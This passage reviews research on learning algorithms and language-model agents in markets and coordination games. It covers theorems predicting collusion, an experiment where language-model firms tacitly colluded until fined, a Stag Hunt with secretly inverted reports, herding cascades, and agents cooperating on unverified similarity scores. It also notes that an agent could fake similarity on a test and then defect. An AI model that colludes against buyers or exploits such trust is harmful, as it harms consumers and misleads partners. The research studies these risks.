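Wang and Wu's first theorem is that an outcome is stochastically stable exactly when it meets two conditions. Every firm's belief must be close to what its rivals actually do, and the lowest transformed value among the firms must be as high as possible among outcomes that meet the first condition. These outcomes are approximate Nash equilibria, in which no firm can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy.

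Firms with accurate beliefs mostly leave an outcome through exploration, and the firm with the lowest transformed value explores most. When it explores, its new belief can change its behaviour so much that all the other firms' beliefs fail their next tests. All the firms then draw new beliefs and can end up at any equilibrium. Over time, the process therefore spends most epochs at equilibria where the least satisfied firm is slowest to leave.

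If all firms use the same *f*, the process selects an equilibrium that pays two firms 15 each over one that pays them 30 and 10, although the total is lower. If the firms use different functions and one firm's transformed value is always the lowest, the process selects the equilibria that are best for that firm. An algorithm that is harder to satisfy can therefore earn its owner more.

### Longer memory and "inevitable" collusion

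In a repeated game, each firm can respond to the last *L* public observations. By Wang and Wu's second theorem, increasing *L* never lowers the selected minimum transformed value. A firm that sees *L* + 1 observations can ignore the oldest and follow any policy that uses *L*. If all firms do this, they act and earn exactly as before. Longer memory therefore keeps every existing outcome available and may add others, so the best available minimum cannot fall. The result holds up to a small error for the profits that firms actually earn, as opposed to those they expect.

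The third theorem applies this to Cournot competition. Wang and Wu first construct a collusive equilibrium with temporary punishments, like the two-round rule in the example. The number of punishment rounds must be greater than the gain from cheating divided by the loss per punishment round. In the example, that ratio is 2/2 = 1, so two rounds are enough for sufficiently patient firms.

The learners don't have to discover this rule. Because it would give each firm about 18 per round, the process must select an outcome that gives the lower-earning firm about as much. Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer stochastically stable. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe accurately enough, and the learning settings are suitable, every stochastically stable outcome is collusive by the paper's measure. For identical firms, profits can come as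 close to the monopoly level as desired if an equal split maximises their joint profit.

The measure is less informative when firms differ. It compares the lowest profit in the selected outcome with the lowest profit under competition. If two firms would earn 10 and 30 under competition, an outcome that pays them 12 and 25 counts as collusive, even though their total profit is lower. The theorem clearly predicts higher profits for every firm only when the firms are identical.

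### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that thresholds for patience, memory and observation errors exist, but their values depend on the market. Every firm's output must be public, and errors must nearly always be smaller than half the gap between neighbouring output levels. Occasional larger errors trigger undeserved punishments. In the example, if such errors occur 1% of the time, they cost each firm at most 0.08 per round. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon lets sellers look up current and past prices of any product, but firms can't usually see how much rivals produce or sell.

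The selected outcome dominates only if firms rarely explore, which makes learning slow. With *ξ* at 0.0001, a firm in the competitive outcome explores after about one in 2.5 million passed tests, and each test follows a long epoch. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long the firms take to leave that outcome. Wang and Wu's word "inevitable" therefore describes where the process spends its time in the very long run, which could be longer than a market lasts.

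The firms also need a model of the market to calculate their best responses, and they have to start and end epochs together. They must restart the game repeatedly with an empty history to test beliefs about the opening rounds. Wang and Wu acknowledge these requirements. Competitors in a real market can't erase its history, and a shared timetable for changing their policies would itself be a form of coordination. Firms that remember more rounds also have to handle many more possible histories. With two firms and 15 prices, there are 225 for one round, 50,625 for two and about 11.4 million for three.

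Commercial pricing software seems far from this design. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) surveyed 185 pricing tools from 130 companies. About half could target or exclude particular competitors, so reacting to rivals' public prices is common. But only 27% were advertised as self-learning, and the researchers couldn't check those claims. Many of the others follow rules the seller sets, such as staying €5 above the cheapest competitor.

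*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market, though a firm could train it beforehand. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that newer neural-network methods learn to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs.

Pricing software can raise prices without meeting the theorem's conditions. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins at German petrol stations rose when both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared algorithms with people in the same experimental market and found that replacing human sellers with algorithms could make a market more collusive.

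### A public record of rules and fines

Competition law generally punishes collusion only when firms have made an agreement, and firms whose algorithms only react to public data may never have made one. A regulator could instead use the same public data to penalise the pattern of behaviour. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for groups of AI agents. It is based on a "governance graph", a public document that lists the statuses an agent can have, the consequences of each, and the evidence that moves an agent from one to another. A log records every decision.

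The same team's companion paper on Cournot markets compares written bans with enforced rules, as mentioned earlier. Two language-model firms could each make up to 100 units of two products. One firm could make the first product for $40 per unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms saw up to 30 rounds of market history and couldn't communicate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each set of rules.

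Under the governance graph, a program with fixed thresholds checked for signs of collusion, such as synchronised changes in output and firms that each specialised in one product. It could move a firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally to a suspension. A firm could regain its standing by supplying both products again. Each firm saw its own status and the other's every round.

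The researchers expect such a system to deter collusion if *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from collusion. In the two-firm example, collusion earns each firm an extra 2 per round, so with a 50% chance of a penalty, *S* would have to be at least 4.

The paper rates each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

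| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean rating in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects, and raised the rating from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played against itself. The threat of penalties was rarely enough. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The experiment doesn't show whether publishing each firm's status helped, because the fines might have worked just as well with private notices.

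A larger problem is that the rating measures how the firms divide the products between them, not what buyers pay. The experiment replicates one by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in which firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Under that experiment's demand and costs, the Nash equilibrium price is about $63. If both firms specialise like this, the price falls to $57.50, and each firm earns slightly less than in the Nash equilibrium. But if each firm makes 30 units of both products, the price is $70, which is the monopoly price, and the rating is 0. The program might still flag the second case, since it also checks for output that stays too similar across firms, but the published ratings would not show it.

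## Language-model agents that share a public transcript

Most of the learners described so far change their policies through reinforcement learning, over many rounds of reward. An agent built on a language model usually keeps the same parameters after deployment. It adapts in context, meaning that earlier text in a conversation is part of its input and can change its next choice. This effect disappears when the conversation ends. An intrinsic reward can't steer such an agent, because no training step uses the reward. Designers can change only what the agent reads, unless they train the model or a component that controls it.

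### Identical models without a signal

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how well 13 language models coordinate without a shared signal. They gave two copies of a model the same payoff table and told each that the other player was running the same model. Each copy chose once, by giving a probability for every action, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate the expected total payoff. There were no earlier rounds, so the copies couldn't adapt even in context.

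A score of 1 means the best possible total and −1 the worst. Zero is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, which involves no randomising. In the "battle of the sexes", two players want to match but prefer different actions. A match pays one of them 3 and the other 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each earns 1.2 on average, so a total of 2.4 scores 0.

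The seven scored games were plain coordination, the Stag Hunt, Chicken, anti-coordination (where players gain by choosing different actions), the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game and the battle of the sexes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the first four games listed and 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three.

The other 11 models were smaller and had published parameters, and their results depended heavily on the game. Gemma 3 12B, for example, did well in the Stag Hunt and the public-goods game but scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. Larger models in this group didn't consistently do better than smaller ones.

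Sinishaw and colleagues explain that identical reasoning helps copies of a model match but gives them no way to choose different roles. This explanation fits the small models' results but not GPT-5.6 Luna's high score of 0.86 in anti-coordination. If two copies choose between two actions with the same probabilities, they differ at most half the time, which scores about 0. Luna's score therefore requires something that distinguishes the copies, most likely their labels, since the protocol runs them as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models saw these labels, they had a simple signal for choosing different roles.

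Coordination was much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three actions per agent, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every game. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of these games because of cost, so the results don't show whether stronger models would also fail.

### A shared number can make agents too similar

A meaningless public number helped Cigler and Faltings's transmitters take turns because each learned its own response to it. But copies of a language model tend to respond to such a number in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) showed this in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, using groups of four agents that each decided once whether to participate. The group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)², where *f* is the share that participated. If each agent participates independently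 with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056.

The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number with no stated purpose. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they divided the identifier by its largest possible value and participated if the result was below 1/3. This worked about as well as independent random choice when each agent had its own identifier. When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Their losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19, above the 0.11 that would have resulted if nobody had ever participated.

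Each agent still participated about a third of the time, so checking agents one by one would not have revealed the problem. Explicitly telling agents to randomise independently reduced it, but 61% and 69% of groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

Numbering the agents from 1 to 4 separated their roles, but not usefully. GPT-6 Sol's agents participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively, an average of 57% instead of 33%. The agents had no feedback to help them correct this, whereas the transmitters could change their tables after every collision.

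### A Stag Hunt with altered reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents played a Stag Hunt with a public transcript they could adapt to. The hunt succeeded if at least three agents hunted stag. Stag hunters each earned 4 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare hunters always earned 2. The agents spoke in a fixed order, each giving an action, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. Later speakers saw all the earlier reports, including those from previous rounds. Games lasted up to four rounds. The study tested seven models, and all five agents in a group used the same model.

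The researchers secretly designated one to four of the agents as corrupted. Whenever a corrupted agent chose an action, the program replaced it with the opposite one and had the model write a new reason to match. The other agents did not know how many reports had been changed or whose.

| | One agent corrupted (20%) | Four agents corrupted (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts that succeeded | 97.2% | 12.3% |
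| Hunts that would have succeeded with the agents' original choices | 97.2% | 77.8% |

Most of the drop follows directly from inverting the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag, inverting two choices leaves three stag hunters, enough for the hunt to succeed, but inverting three leaves only two. With four corrupted agents, the hunt can succeed only if at least two of them originally chose hare. The fall from 97.2% to 77.8% reflects a change in what the agents chose, but part of it could have causes other than corruption, because Liu and colleagues had no matching five-agent games without corruption.

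The transcript seemed to influence the agents. An agent was an estimated 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were of stag than if none were. This is a correlation, and the history shared by agents in the same game could explain part of it.

The experiment is a weaker test of false signals than its description suggests. The program changed both the reported action and the action that counted in the game, so the transcript correctly showed what each agent had done. An agent that trusted the transcript was wrong only about what the others had intended. Testing trust in a false record would require changing the report but not the action, which the researchers list as future work.

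### How one false report can spread

The payoffs show what could happen in that missing experiment. An agent should hunt stag if it thinks the hunt has at least a 1/2 chance of succeeding. Suppose the first agent hunts stag and the transcript records this. The second agent then needs only one of the remaining three to join, so it should hunt stag if it thinks each of them has more than a 0.21 chance of joining. If the transcript falsely records hare and the second agent believes it, that agent will think it needs two of the three, and the threshold rises to 0.50.

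If this leads the second agent to hunt hare, the third needs both remaining agents to hunt stag, and its threshold is 0.71. If the third hunts hare too, the fourth sees three hare reports and concludes that the hunt has already failed. The fourth and fifth then also choose hare, and the hunt does fail. The next round begins with five hare reports, four of which are accurate because the one false report led those agents to hunt hare.

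Every agent in this example responds sensibly to what it reads, but later agents treat the reports as independent evidence even though most of them derive from the first. Private reports would do less damage because a false one would directly mislead only its recipient.

Other experiments suggest that language models are prone to this kind of herding. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares models with a human benchmark in 13 experiments in which agents recommended songs and could see which were popular. The models were generally more likely than people to follow an early lead, and they corrected themselves less consistently. Reasoning models followed the crowd less but didn't always recover from a bad start. The agents had no incentive to be accurate, so the result may not carry over fully to games with payoffs.

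*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models judging applications in sequence agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected errors less than 0.1% of the time. The low correction rate is more worrying because it means later reviewers add almost no protection against a mistake by the first. High agreement alone could mean that the models would have reached the same judgment independently.

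### DICE: an entropy bonus and a short public message

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a public signal with an added reward. A coordinator sends three language-model agents a message of at most 70 tokens (words or parts of words), the agents answer separately, and the coordinator combines their answers. The message and the combined answer are public, while each agent's work stays private.

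Both versions of the method use reinforcement learning. DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged and trains a small control layer that chooses settings such as how randomly each model writes. DICE-FT also trains the language models. In both, an agent learns from its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied:

$$R_i + \alpha H(\pi_i), \qquad H(\pi_i) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln \pi_i(a).$$

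*H* is the entropy of the agent's policy, which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The temperature *α* sets the size of the bonus.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two players earn 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. Without the bonus, the game has three equilibria: both choose L, both choose R, or both randomise. With the bonus, only one equilibrium remains above a temperature of about 0.26. By the paper's equations, both players choose L about 97.5% of the time at that temperature and earn about 0.95 each, so removing the worse equilibrium leaves them about 5% below the best payoff.

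However, a unique equilibrium may not be a good one. In this game, L is also the better choice against a partner who picks at random. In the introduction's Stag Hunt, hare is the better choice against such a partner, and a temperature of 1 removed the stag equilibrium instead. The entropy bonus favours the action that is safer with an unpredictable partner, whether or not it leads to the better outcome.

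The researchers tested DICE on eleven benchmarks covering reasoning, planning, information gathering and cooperative games. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than the best prompting method with models of the same size. DICE-FT beat the best comparable method for training several agents by 8.5 points. But that training method averaged only 71.3%, less than a single prompted model, so DICE-FT's larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline.

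DICE-PC also makes eight attempts at each problem and selects the best. The following averages over the same six benchmarks separate this advantage from the effect of the learned control layer.

| | One attempt | Several attempts, best selected |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

With one attempt, three agents scored 1.3 points higher when the settings were learned than when they were fixed. The gain was larger in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the score from 18.7 to 14.3, and removing the coordinator lowered it to 15.2, so both the added reward and the shared message seem to matter in Hanabi.

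The theory guarantees a unique equilibrium if the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' choices affect one another. The researchers estimated this measure only in Hanabi, where they report that the temperature exceeded it by 0.074. But they list the lowest temperature as 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with that margin unless the estimate was negative. The calculation required too much computation on the larger benchmarks, so the gains there don't show that DICE removed competing equilibria. All eleven benchmarks give the agents a common goal, so they don't test how the method would work for agents with conflicting interests.

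### Telling agents how similar they are

A similarity score can change the behaviour of deployed models without further training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs, and that the other player knew this too. In their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing.

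The researchers tested nine models at scores from 0% to 100%, with ten samples for each decision. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

Many of the models' written explanations treat the score as the probability *b* that the other player will make the same choice, and assume that it will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting 1, so cooperation is better if *b* is above 1/2. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 9, with matching increases for a lone defector, most of the models began to cooperate at lower scores, as this calculation predicts. Anastassacos and colleagues' introspective reward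 involves similar arithmetic, since it also gives weight to how a strategy would do against a copy of itself. However, that weight changed the reward agents learned from, whereas a sentence in the prompt changes how a language model reasons.

By the standard reasoning in the introduction, no signal should help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This signal works only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is rational, and GPT-5.4 mini rejects it in its explanations.

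The similarity score mattered less in the Stag Hunt, where most models already hunted stag without one. It was mainly low scores that changed behavior, by discouraging agents from taking the risk of hunting stag. In a three-player public-goods game, only Gemini 3 Flash, of the five models tested, cooperated at high rates. Cooperation of this kind between competing sellers would be collusion, and the language-model firms in the previous section often colluded without a similarity score.

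The models often failed to check whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised such scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from how often five models gave the same answers to test questions. The models' average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 1.73 with scores based on moral questions, but only 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection, with scores based on difficult academic questions. When the models instead judged their similarity from each other's answers and explanations, average payoffs ranged from 1.55 to 1.73. They tended to rate themselves as highly similar even where their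 answers differed widely.

An agent could exploit this by imitating its partner on the test and defecting in the game. The researchers warn against relying on scores that agents can't verify. They leave to future work games with several moves and agents whose behaviour, and therefore similarity, changes over time.
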